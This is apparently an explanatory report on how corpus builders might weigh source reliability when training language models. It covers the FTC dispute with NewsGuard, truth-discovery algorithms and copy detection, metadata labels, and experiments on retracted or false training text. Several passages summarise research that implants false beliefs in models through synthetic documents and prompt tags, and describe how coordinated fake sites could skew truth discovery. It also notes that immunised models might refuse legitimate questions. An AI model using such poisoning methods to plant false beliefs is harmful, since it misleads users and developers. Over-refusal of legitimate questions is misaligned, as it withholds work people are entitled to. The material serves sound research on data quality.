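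As a condition of the merger between the advertising companies Omnicom and Interpublic, the FTC also barred the merged company from making agreements that steer advertising according to publishers' political viewpoints. The final order defines these to include views on "the veracity of news reporting" and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics", wording the FTC broadened after comments from Newsmax and others. NewsGuard calls the order a blacklist, while Ferguson says that it doesn't name NewsGuard and that the change addressed concerns about boycotts.

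NewsGuard sued in February 2026, asking a federal court in Washington to block both the demand and the merger condition. The FTC denied retaliating. According to *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* (Foretek, 2026), it also accused the company of mischaracterising Ferguson's remarks. In April the agency settled with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, which the FTC (2026) described as action against collusion. The settlements impose essentially the same restrictions as the Omnicom order, except where an advertiser explicitly asks for such steering, according to *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker).

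The FTC then withdrew its demand for records, saying it no longer needed them. NewsGuard told the court that the settlements had made matters worse by closing off more customers. The judge refused a preliminary injunction because the company had not shown irreparable harm, but she left it free to ask again. NewsGuard appealed. At a hearing in early October, appeals judges questioned its lawyer about what harm it had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet.

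### Ratings in AI training

The orders restrict advertising companies, so AI developers can still license the ratings, which NewsGuard has offered them since February 2023. Sibarium reports that NewsGuard sells the data in a machine-readable format and encouraged developers to use it in "supervised learning", in which a model trains on labelled examples or sample answers. For a language model, this normally comes after pretraining. Ratings used at that stage could teach a model which sources to trust, but they wouldn't change which web pages it had already learned from.

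Developers can buy ratings for training, but the offer doesn't show that any have trained on them. A developer could also use ratings to choose which pages a chatbot reads when it searches the web, or use NewsGuard's separate database of false claims to check the chatbot's answers. Neither use would change a claim's effective weight in pretraining, so a report that an AI company "uses NewsGuard" is not evidence that the ratings affected its corpus. The open corpora described earlier rely on spam lists, language filters and quality classifiers, not reliability ratings.

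## Estimating which sources are accurate from their claims

A corpus builder could estimate a site's accuracy by comparing its claims with what other sites say about the same things. This could work even for a site that nobody has rated or linked to. But the builder has to decide which claims are true without yet knowing which sites are accurate.

### Majority voting

The simplest method counts each site's claim as one vote and accepts the most common answer. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet worked out when this succeeds for a question with two possible answers. As *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) explains, if the voters are independent and each is right with the same probability above one half, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If independent sites are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right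 63% of the time with 11 sites, 84% with 101, and 99.9% with 1,001.

If each site were right only 45% of the time, a majority of 1,001 independent sites would almost always be wrong. If the sites aren't independent, adding more of them may not help. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* gives the extreme case in which all voters vote the same way. If a thousand sites all repeat one source that is right 55% of the time, their majority is also right only 55% of the time.

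*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) shows that when a question has many possible answers, the true one can get the most votes even if most sources are wrong, provided that each source is more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one. With ten equally common false answers, an accuracy just above 1 in 11, or about 9%, is enough.

### Weighting votes by accuracy

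A builder who knows how accurate each site is can do better by giving accurate sites more weight. According to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that the best weight for a source with accuracy a, when there are two possible answers and the sources are independent, is

weight = log(a / (1 − a))

If both answers start out equally likely, a claim from this source multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by a / (1 − a). The formula takes the natural logarithm of this factor, which turns multiplication into addition, so the builder can add up the weights behind each answer.

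| Accuracy of source | Weight |
|---|---|
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 55% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | −2.20 |

A source that is right half the time counts for nothing, and one that is usually wrong counts as evidence for the other answer.

Suppose a site with 90% accuracy disagrees with several 55% sites. Ten of them have a combined weight of 2.01 and lose, while eleven have 2.21 and narrowly win, though the two answers are then almost equally likely. But if the eleven pages are copies of one page, they should count as one source with a weight of 0.20. The 90% site is then right with a probability of 88%, so a builder who missed the copying would choose the wrong answer in most such cases.

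Copying does even more damage when there are many possible answers. With n equally common false answers, a site's weight becomes log(n × a / (1 − a)). For n = 10, a 55% site has a weight of 2.50 and a 90% site has 4.50, so two 55% sites that agree outweigh the 90% site. This is reasonable if the two sites are independent, because they would rarely make the same mistake, but it is a serious error if one copied the other.

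### Truth discovery

In practice nobody knows the accuracies in advance. Truth discovery is the field that tries to resolve conflicting claims by estimating the reliability of each source at the same time, as Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) describe it in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*. A typical algorithm has four steps:

1. Give every source the same starting accuracy, such as 80%.
2. For each question, add up the weights of the sources behind each answer, and convert the totals into probabilities.
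3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The conversion in step 2 is

probability of an answer = e^(its total weight) / sum of e^(total weight) over all possible answers

If a source gives four answers with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, its new estimated accuracy is the average, 0.7. Its claims count for less in the next round than those of a source at 0.9.

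Since all sources start with equal weight, the first round is a majority vote. Sources that agree with the majority then gain weight, which makes the majority's answers look more certain. This helps if the majority is mostly right, but it can entrench a mistake that many sites have copied.

### Detecting copies

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava illustrate the problem with five sources that list where five computer scientists work. Source 1 is right about everyone. Sources 4 and 5 copy source 3, and source 5 adds one error of its own.

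| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UCI | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
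| Halevy | Google | Google | UW | UW | UW |

A majority vote gives the wrong answer for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. Estimating the sources' accuracies makes the results worse, because sources 3 and 4 appear the most accurate.

The researchers' solution relies on shared mistakes. Two careful sources will often agree because both are right, but they will rarely give the same wrong answer unless one copied the other or both copied a third. Suppose each source is wrong 20% of the time, there are 100 possible wrong answers to each question, and a copier copies 80% of its answers. Each comparison then changes the odds that two sources are connected by copying as follows:

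| The two sources give | Odds of copying |
|---|---|
| The same true answer | × 1.2 |
| The same false answer | × 400 |
| Different answers | ÷ 5 |

A single shared mistake is therefore stronger evidence of copying than 30 shared true answers. Because the true answers aren't known in advance, the algorithm updates its estimate of copying in each round, along with its other estimates. It then gives likely copiers less weight but still counts them, since even a copier gives some answers independently. At these settings, eleven copies of one page count as about 1.25 votes in total when the copying is certain.

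In the example, copy detection alone corrects the entries for Dewitt and Halevy. Adding accuracy estimates also corrects the entry for Carey in the fourth round, as source 1 gains weight. By the eleventh round, source 1's estimated accuracy has risen to 97% and source 5's has fallen to 21%.

The researchers tested the method on 24,364 listings of computer science books from 877 online bookstores, many of which gave conflicting lists of authors. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books.

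| Method | Author lists correct |
|---|---|
| Most common list | 71% |
| Accuracy weights only | 79% |
| Copy detection only | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, with partial credit for similar lists | 89% |

With only 100 books, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the gain from 71% to 87% is substantial. The algorithm also estimated the stores' accuracy fairly well. Its estimates with partial credit differed from the measured accuracies by 8 points on average for the 46 stores with enough checked books.

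In the same test, ten of the stores were each the likely source for more than ten others. A vote among these ten alone was right only 58% of the time, compared with 71% for all stores. Having fewer votes per book may explain part of the gap, but the result does not support treating widely copied stores as authorities.

### Stock prices and flight times

A larger comparison, *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015), found that these methods can also backfire. It used data collected in 2011 from 55 stock-market sites and 38 flight-tracking sites. Sites disagreed about 83% of the stock figures and 39% of the flight details, even after the researchers allowed for small differences. The researchers had expected these sites to be careful, since mistakes about stocks and flights can be costly.

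| Method | Stocks | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Most common value | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| Most common value, known copiers removed | 92.3% | 92.7% |
| Estimated accuracies, no copy detection | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| Estimated accuracies with copy detection | 89.2% | 94.3% |
| Measured accuracies and known copiers supplied | 95.8% | 96.0% |

On the flight data, weighting by estimated accuracy did worse than a plain vote. Several groups of sites shared the same poor data, including a group of four that was right only 53% of the time. Because these sites agreed with one another, the algorithm rated them as accurate and marked down the sites that disagreed. Copy detection fixed most of this problem, but it made results worse on the stock data because it treated figures very close to the right one as false, so sites that shared such figures looked like copiers.

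The last row of the table suggests that the weighted vote works well and that the hard part is estimating the accuracies. Every method the researchers tried beat the plain vote, though sometimes only slightly, when given accuracies measured against reference sites.

Copy detection also takes a lot of computation because it compares sources in pairs. Li, Dong and colleagues report in *Scaling up Copy Detection* that it can make truth finding 10 to 100 times slower. Comparing every pair among 5.6 million websites would take about 16 trillion comparisons.

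### Knowledge-Based Trust

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), from Google, is the best-known attempt to apply truth discovery to the whole web. It defines a site's trustworthiness as the probability that a fact it states is correct. The team used 16 software systems to extract 2.8 billion facts from more than 2 billion pages. Each fact had three parts, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA".

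The extraction software introduces far more errors than the pages contain, so a simple count would often attribute the software's errors to a site. In one of the paper's examples, five extraction systems read eight pages and produce 12 votes for Obama being American and 12 for his being Kenyan. Some of the systems are unreliable, so the model first estimates what is on each page. It estimates that four pages give his nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. It then weighs the pages against one another and, assuming that each page is 60% accurate and that there are ten possible false answers, calculates a 99.5% probability that he is American.

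The researchers scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. They included only those from which, by the model's estimate, the software had correctly extracted at least five facts. The scored websites were about a fifth of those in the collection, but hundreds of times as many as NewsGuard has rated.

In a random sample of 2,000 sites, the scores had almost no relationship with PageRank, the measure based on links. The researchers checked ten facts from each of 100 sites that scored above 0.9, and judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of sites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by trustworthiness.

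This is encouraging evidence that a site can be accurate without being popular, and that its claims can reveal this. But the check covered only high-scoring sites, so it doesn't show how many good sites the method scored too low. A gossip site in the bottom half could also still have scored about 0.8, since 52% of all sites scored above that. And a site can score high by stating easy facts. Twelve of the 100 sites failed the check because too many of their facts were trivial, as when a site about Hindi films states that each film is in Hindi.

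The researchers also had no solution to copying at this scale. Their model treats sites as independent, so if many sites copied the same false fact, each copy would count as separate evidence.

### When agreement is misleading

Removing copies doesn't help when independent sources make the same mistake. Li, Dong and colleagues examined 20 errors that the best method made on the flight data. In seven, more than half of the sites gave the wrong value, and at most three other sites agreed with the airline. Popular misconceptions cause the same problem. Once a myth wins the vote, two sites that repeat it appear to share a true answer, which is hardly any evidence of copying.

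New findings that contradict an established view face a similar problem. Suppose 20 papers with an estimated accuracy of 70% report that a drug works, and one new paper with an estimated accuracy of 90% reports that it doesn't. The totals are 16.9 against 2.2, so the algorithm would assign a probability near 1 that the new paper is wrong, and would lower its estimated accuracy. If all 20 papers relied on one flawed trial, they should count as roughly one source, and the totals would favor the new paper by 2.20 to 0.85. Copy detection would probably miss this, because it relies on shared mistakes across many questions and these papers may have only one in common. The new paper could still be wrong, but the number of papers that contradict it is poor evidence of that unless they tested the drug separately.

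People who want to spread a false claim can exploit the same weakness. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava simulated groups of fake sources that all gave the same false answer, and added them to 25 ordinary sources, only five of which were independent. Even 1,000 fake sources couldn't change one answer if they copied everything else from a single source. But six were enough if they copied only half of their other answers and chose the rest at random, because they then looked independent. Four were enough if the source they copied was right about everything else and they copied 80% of its answers. With this second approach, changing five answers took more than 700 sources. Copy detection is a good defence against crude spam, but a small group of sites could build a record of accurate sports results and weather reports, then use it to support one false claim.

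The method doesn't suit opinions, because it assumes that each question has one true answer. If sites disagreed about whether a tax is fair, the algorithm would treat the less common view as an error and lower its accuracy estimate for every site that published it. Google's version mostly avoided this by extracting only simple facts that fit into a database. That restriction also excludes most of the content of an essay or news analysis, so the score is weak evidence of whether a site's arguments are sound.

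Starting from known facts can prevent some of these failures. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues used Freebase, a large public database, to set the starting accuracies. This raised a measure of how well the method ranked true facts above false ones from 0.44 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect. But they also used Freebase to label facts as true or false in the test, so a page that corrected an error in Freebase would have counted as wrong, and some of the gain may only reflect agreement with Freebase.

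The same difficulty affects the stock-market test. Its correct answers came from a vote among five well-known financial sites. One of the five, Bloomberg, scored only 83%, possibly because it defines some financial figures differently.

### Whether models learn source reliability unaided

A language model might learn which sources are reliable without any of these algorithms. If one source's statements usually match the rest of the corpus, learning this could lower the model's loss on other text. Krestnikov's experiments don't rule this out, because they included no clues about the source.

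In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether a model can estimate which sources are accurate from their claims. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. Two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting accounts of each chatbot's task. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions without a source, each matching one of the two accounts. The researchers varied how often these descriptions matched TechNews, then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did.

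| Share of unsourced descriptions matching TechNews | Model's answers matching TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model had seen both descriptions of these 20 chatbots equally often, so frequency can't explain the result. At 75% reliability, it followed the better source 92% of the time, which is closer to a weighted vote than to matching the source's track record. It also seems to slightly prefer TechNews for some other reason, since the rate was 60% in the last row, where neither source was better.

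This was an easy test, with only two clearly labelled sources. It also measured only whether the model could recall the better source's description. Berglund and colleagues then tested whether the model would act on that description, but the early results were inconclusive.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, asked whether a source's record affects how much a model learns from its later statements. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in two stages, using facts about 4,000 famous people.

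In the first stage, the researchers replaced names with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. The training text included questions and answers about xyz, along with definitions saying who xyz was. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers, while those with the second never did. In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new strings with both tags, but no questions about them. All of the new definitions were correct, so the tags were the only reason to treat them differently.

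The model then answered questions about the new strings more accurately when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The researchers call the difference small but significant, and it held across 20 repetitions with different random strings and groupings. The effect became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. It also appeared in other model families, including Llama 2.

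This finding may not apply to pretraining, for several reasons. The researchers used only artificial data, and they don't have a conclusive explanation for the effect. When they asked the model directly whom a string stood for, it did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one, which is hard to explain if the model simply learned to trust the reliable tag. The effect also weakened as the number of examples in each training step increased, and pretraining steps usually contain far more text. Every definition in the experiment also began with its tag, but a web page in a corpus may not indicate its source unless the corpus builder adds it.

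Even if large models learn this way, they won't always become more accurate. In another version of the experiment, the tags matched the accuracy of the definitions 95% of the time, and the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one. On the web, this would give a respected outlet's occasional mistakes more influence than a disreputable site's accurate reports. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also warn that widespread conspiracy theories could make an unreliable source look reliable, because many other pages would appear to confirm its claims.

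## Filtering, reweighting and labelling documents

A corpus builder can act on a retraction record, a site rating or an estimate of accuracy in three main ways. Filtering removes documents that score too low, and reweighting trains the model more often on documents that score high, so both change a claim's effective weight. Labelling keeps every document and leaves that weight unchanged, but writes the document's source or score in front of the text so that the model can learn to treat sources differently.

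### What a cut-off removes

A filter keeps every document that scores above a cut-off. No score separates sound documents from flawed ones perfectly, so the filter also removes some sound ones. Suppose a topic has 1,000 documents, 100 of them flawed, and the filter keeps 70% of the sound documents and 20% of the flawed ones. The remaining 630 sound and 20 flawed documents have a flawed share of 3%, down from 10%. The filter also removes 270 sound documents, or about three for every flawed one. If only 20 of the 1,000 had been flawed, the same filter would have removed about 18 sound documents for every flawed one. Strict filtering is therefore easiest to justify on topics with a lot of flawed material.

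Rare facts suffer most. If a fact appears on n pages and the filter keeps each page with probability k, independently of the others, the chance that the fact disappears from the corpus is

(1 − k)ⁿ

DCLM's filter keeps a tenth of all pages. If a filter like this kept each page independently, the dataset would lose a fact that appears on three pages 73% of the time, but would almost always keep one that appears on 50. In practice, pages about the same town or rare disease probably get similar scores, so the filter can remove whole subjects.

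Filtering twice with the same score also seems to achieve little. The DCLM corpus is already filtered with a quality classifier. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) kept only the 70% of its documents that the same classifier scored highest. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on this selection averaged 56.0% on ten benchmark tasks, compared with 55.7% without the extra filtering. A credibility score might work better as a second filter because it would measure something new, but this experiment didn't test one.

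### Reweighting and effective sample size

Reweighting avoids the sharp cut-off. One common formula gives a document with score s the weight

w = e^(βs)

and samples documents in proportion to their weights. The constant β sets how strongly the score matters. At β = 0 all documents count equally, and as β grows the result approaches a filter that keeps only the top scorers. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 1.6, a document with the top score counts about five times as much as one with the bottom score. Of all the weightings that reach a given average score, this one changes the corpus least, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

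The right β depends on the units of the score. In truth discovery, a source with accuracy a gets a voting weight of log(a / (1 − a)). Using this weight as s with β = 1 would make a source with 99% accuracy count 81 times as much as one with 55%. A corpus built this way would consist mostly of a few sources, though the same ratio may be right for settling a factual dispute. Setting β = 0.5 reduces the ratio to 9.

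Heavier weights leave the corpus with less variety, and the effective sample size measures how much less:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Suppose the 10 most credible documents in a set of 100 get a weight of 5 and the other 90 get a weight of 1. The weights add up to 140, and the credible documents account for 50 of that, so their share of training rises from 10% to 36%. The squared weights add up to 340, and 140² / 340 is about 58. An average calculated from the weighted corpus, such as average document length, would be about as uncertain as one calculated from 58 equally weighted documents. The table gives results for other weights. Its last column assumes that the training run is as long as the original corpus.

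| Weight of the top tenth | Its share of training | Effective sample size | Passes over the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 18% | 93% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 36% | 58% | 3.6 |
| 10 | 53% | 33% | 5.3 |
| 20 | 69% | 21% | 6.9 |
| All other documents removed | 100% | 10% | 10 |

The effective sample size only roughly indicates what a model loses, because it treats documents as equally informative and independent. The number of passes over the text is a more direct guide. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to about four passes over the same text are almost as useful as the same amount of new text, and that further passes help less and less. By that standard, a fivefold weight does little harm, but training on only the top tenth would waste a lot of computation.

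Repeating favoured documents also reinforces their mistakes. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) trained models on synthetic documents that asserted a false claim, varying the number of distinct documents while keeping the amount of training fixed. For plausible claims, repeating a small set worked about as well as using a large one. For one claim that blatantly contradicted the model's knowledge, replacing 40,000 distinct documents with 2,000 repeated ones lowered the share of answers that agreed with the claim from 80% to 50%. An error in a respected source is usually plausible, so a model could learn it from a few heavily repeated pages.

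Upweighting the most credible documents may also improve accuracy less than removing the least credible ones. Suppose 10% of a corpus is flawed, including 2% of the most credible tenth and half of the least credible tenth. Giving the most credible tenth a fivefold weight lowers the flawed share of training to 7.7%. Removing the least credible tenth lowers it to 5.6%, and the effective sample size falls only to 90% of the original. These proportions are invented, and the result would differ for a score that identifies excellent documents better than terrible ones. But most available credibility signals, such as retractions and lists of fabricated-news sites, identify bad documents.

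### Putting the source in front of the text

Labelling avoids both the loss of documents from filtering and the repetition that reweighting can cause. It is usually done through metadata conditioning, in which the builder puts a document's web address or score before its text during training. The model can then learn how often each continuation occurs in each source, instead of how often it occurs overall.

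This alone doesn't make a false claim less likely when a question comes without a label. In that case, a model that matched the corpus perfectly would average over the sources:

p(answer | question) = sum over sources of p(source | question) × p(answer | source, question)

In the earlier example of effective weight, a model trained with labels could learn that the false claim comes from low-grade sites, but it would still assign the false version a 69% probability when the prompt has no label. Labels help when the prompt includes the label of a good source, or when they change what the model learns in some less direct way.

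Gao and colleagues tested the idea at scale with a method called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, they put the site's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. The loss covered only the document, so the model didn't have to predict the domain. The last 10% of training used plain text so that the model would work without domains. This step matters because a model trained only on text with domains averaged 50.3% when tested without them.

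After training on 160 billion tokens, the MeCo model averaged 56.7% over the ten tasks, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. MeCo also helped on two other corpora and on models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, although the researchers ran each experiment only once. On TruthfulQA, the test of common myths included in the ten tasks, the score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%. With about 800 questions, that rise could be chance, and the extra filtering and the longer training each raised the score to 37.8%.

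Labels also gave the researchers some control over the finished model. When they put the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, before common-sense questions, the model got 60.9% right, compared with 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with an address from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The model had evidently learned some of the differences between text from different sites. But invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also helped, and these can only work through the words they contain, so an unreliable site with a reassuring name could benefit in the same way.

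### Grouping or reputation

MeCo worked about as well without the sites' names, so its success may not depend on the model learning which sites to trust. When Gao and colleagues replaced each site's address with a random string, so that every Wikipedia page began with the same meaningless code, the average score was still 56.7%. Short topic descriptions written by another language model did almost as well (56.6%), although they contained nothing about the source. Keeping only the ending of the address, such as "org", gave 56.2%.

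The benefit therefore seems to come from grouping similar documents, not from the reputation attached to a site's name. A model could still learn that the pages behind one code are usually accurate, much as in the experiments on implicit meta-learning. But the topic labels make this less likely to be the main cause, because a topic contains both good and bad pages. Gao and colleagues leave open whether the model learns to prioritise useful sources or simply organises the corpus better without distinguishing good sources from bad.

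In later experiments, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu with several kinds of label. A model trained with full web addresses matched the benchmark average of ordinary training on 100 billion tokens after 60 billion, but only when the test prompts included five worked examples. Without examples, the fully trained models scored almost the same, 46.9% with addresses and 46.7% without. The researchers also tried MeCo itself and did not reproduce its gain, possibly because they used different data and tests.

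Quality scores had no effect on their own in this study, and adding them to web addresses removed the benefit of using the addresses alone. The scores were FineWeb-Edu's ratings for educational value, rounded to whole numbers, which left only three different labels.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, repeated the test with scores given to one decimal place. Training with these scores for 60 billion tokens also matched ordinary training for 100 billion. The averages below are across nine tasks after 100 billion tokens of training.

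| Label in front of each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Quality score, rounded to whole numbers | 46.6% |
| Quality score, to one decimal place | 47.3% |
| Broad topic and format | 46.7% |
| Detailed topic and format | 47.3% |
| Five blank tokens that the model learns to use | 47.1% |

The researchers conclude that labels must be fine-grained to help. This fits the idea of grouping, since three labels sort a corpus into only three very large groups. The last row suggests that some of the gain requires no information about the document, because the blank tokens contained none. All of these differences are about a point or less, and a model trained with both addresses and detailed scores ended up about level with one trained without labels.

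None of these studies labelled documents with evidence about accuracy, so they are weak evidence about what reliability ratings would do. Still, the failure of coarse scores is discouraging for a plan to sort sites into "reliable", "mixed" and "unreliable". In *Beyond URLs*, putting the coarse quality score after the document and training the model to predict it raised the average to 47.1%. The same method seems worth trying with reliability ratings, although the model might learn to imitate the raters' biases as well as their judgments.

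### Whether warnings work during training

A warning is the most explicit label possible, and publishers already put one on retracted papers. If warnings worked, model developers could keep retracted papers in a corpus, and models would learn that those papers are unreliable.

Slocum and colleagues tested warnings on false claims of varying plausibility. They further trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents per claim, mixed with ordinary web text, and measured how often its answers agreed with the claim, which they call belief. They also checked whether this belief survived challenges and affected related tasks. The claims ranged from more plausible ones, such as one about a golfer's decision in 2022 and another that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane, to blatantly false ones, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

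In one version, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. Another version added a summary of which parts were false. Both warnings reduced agreement with the blatantly false claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones, and making the warnings more conspicuous didn't help. Yet when the researchers asked models whether these documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the warning and identified the documents as false.

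A warning can fail, perhaps because the training objective rewards the model for predicting the false sentence whatever comes before it. In these experiments, what the model learned carried over to questions without a warning, although it could in principle have learned the sentence only as something that follows a warning.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, found something similar with code. He trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on insecure code, either presented as correct or wrapped in warnings such as "DO NOT USE". He then asked the model for programs that could easily contain the same weaknesses.

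| Training text | Insecure answers |
|---|---|
| No further training | 16.7% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the weaknesses, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references, such as fiction about hacking | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

Enkhbayar concludes that warnings provide essentially no protection, which is somewhat too strong. All six percentages are consistent with 30 prompts per condition, and with so few prompts the margin of error on the difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is about 20 points. The test could therefore have missed a moderate benefit, but the warnings clearly didn't bring the rate anywhere near its original level.

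Every answer from the model trained on warnings also contained the warning format. The model had learned warnings and insecure code as a single pattern and reproduced both. This is useless for code, since the program is still insecure, but it might be acceptable for a scientific claim, because an answer that describes a finding and adds that the journal retracted the paper is correct.

### What this means for retracted papers

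These results suggest that writing "RETRACTED" in front of a paper is a poor substitute for removing it. Retracted findings are usually plausible enough to have passed peer review, and Slocum and colleagues' warnings failed for plausible claims.

These results may not carry over to pretraining, because both experiments trained existing models on concentrated material instead of mixing it into pretraining data. In *Believe It or Not*, models typically began to agree with a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. A corpus might contain a retracted paper only a few times, so the paper itself may teach the model little, with or without a warning. The many later texts that repeat the finding without a warning probably matter more.

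Removing the paper also has a drawback, because the model then can't learn from it that the retraction happened. A reasonable compromise would be to drop the paper but keep the retraction notice, or a short statement of what the journal retracted and why. Enkhbayar's results offer some support for this. Training on descriptions of the weaknesses produced far fewer insecure answers than training on code with warnings, though possibly still more than no training at all.

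The content of the statement may matter as well. In an informal experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, the user gabeorosan found that simply stating that a document was false had little effect during further training. Attributing the document to a known fiction author, or adding a credible expert's statement that it was false, reduced the model's agreement significantly more. If this holds up, a notice that explains how investigators found fabricated data should work better than a one-word label. The finding is slightly at odds with another result from Slocum and colleagues, who replaced the people and institutions in their documents with famous ones, invented ones or none, and found no strong effect. Perhaps a source's prestige matters less than a recognisable reason for doubt.

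Slocum and colleagues found one instruction that kept the model from agreeing with even the plausible claims. They turned the documents into conversations, put a description of the false claims at the top, and told the model to pretend the claims were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer gave false answers. They suggest that the model had learned to play a role instead of changing its ordinary answers. The same instruction worked only partly in front of ordinary documents, so a model builder would probably have to rewrite each document as a conversation, which is feasible for retracted papers but not for every doubtful page on the web.

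### Training on falsehoods with corrections

Some researchers want to train models on more falsehoods, each paired with a correction. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, call this immunisation. They argue that removing false claims from a corpus doesn't teach a model to reject them. The model may never have seen a particular rumour, but it has learned the style of rumours, including vague references to experts and questions with false assumptions.

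In one study, researchers paired 1,611 claims that fact-checkers had found false with corrections, and mixed the pairs with 30,609 ordinary questions and answers, so that the pairs made up 5% of the examples. They further trained four models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on this mixture. On average, TruthfulQA accuracy rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and the models rejected 76.0% of 200 new false claims, up from 45.8%.

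This doesn't contradict the failure of warnings, because the two kinds of training reward different outputs. A warned document trains the model to produce the false text. In immunisation, the false claim is the input and the correction is the output:

loss = average of −log p(next token of correction | false claim, correction so far)

The model therefore learns how to respond to a false claim. An experiment by Slocum and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained models on conversations that repeated a false claim, and agreement with the claim was lower when the loss covered only the assistant's replies than when it also covered the user's messages.

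The protection partly transfers to new subjects. A model trained only on false health claims rejected 84.2% of new health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political claims. In Mistral 7B, mixing in 5% false claims raised the rejection rate from 47.5% to 79.0%. Using 20% raised it only to 85.0% and lowered the score on a general knowledge test by about 3 points.

The gains probably overstate how much more truthful the models became. All 200 test claims were false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%, and TruthfulQA also tends to reward denials. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that immunised models might refuse legitimate questions, but the tests didn't measure how often the models rejected true claims. Raza and colleagues also seem to have compared the immunised models only with the originals, so some of the improvement could come from the 30,609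 ordinary examples. The method is also limited to claims that a person has checked.

Models may be able to learn what a label means in a more general way. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained a model on thousands of false claims, each placed inside a special tag and followed by documents that treated it as true. The trained model then tended to accept new claims that appeared in the tag. On simple questions, the share of responses that followed a new claim without mentioning the tag rose from 9% to 86%. The starting figure is low partly because the original model often went along with a claim but said it came from the prompt, and the scoring didn't count those responses.

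Research that aimed to give models false beliefs for safety tests suggests that a model can learn what a label means from the texts that follow it, provided there are enough varied examples. A developer could try the reverse by putting a "retracted" tag before texts that consistently treat the finding as unreliable. This is untested, but it would teach the model what the tag means much more effectively than a warning followed by the original paper.

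### Telling a model that a source is unreliable

Labels can also work after training, when a chatbot reads web pages to answer a question. If the chatbot could discount unreliable pages, that would partly make up for training that treated all sources alike.

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, examined this form of media literacy. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, and had GPT-4o write about them in the style of sources that ranged from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction. Each document came with a web address or a note that its source was unknown. The models also received irrelevant web pages and an instruction to ignore untrustworthy sources. There were three tasks:

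- Answer a question when only an untrustworthy source contains the answer. The model should say that it doesn't know.
- Answer a question when a reliable and an unreliable source disagree slightly.
- Write a factual summary from one reliable and one unreliable source.

The table gives the range of failure rates when the unreliable source was 4chan, fan fiction or an unattributed rant.

| Model | Only a bad source | Two sources disagree | Summary |
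|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99–100% | 10–28% | 20–46% |
| o4-mini | 96–100% | 1–7% | 24–42% |
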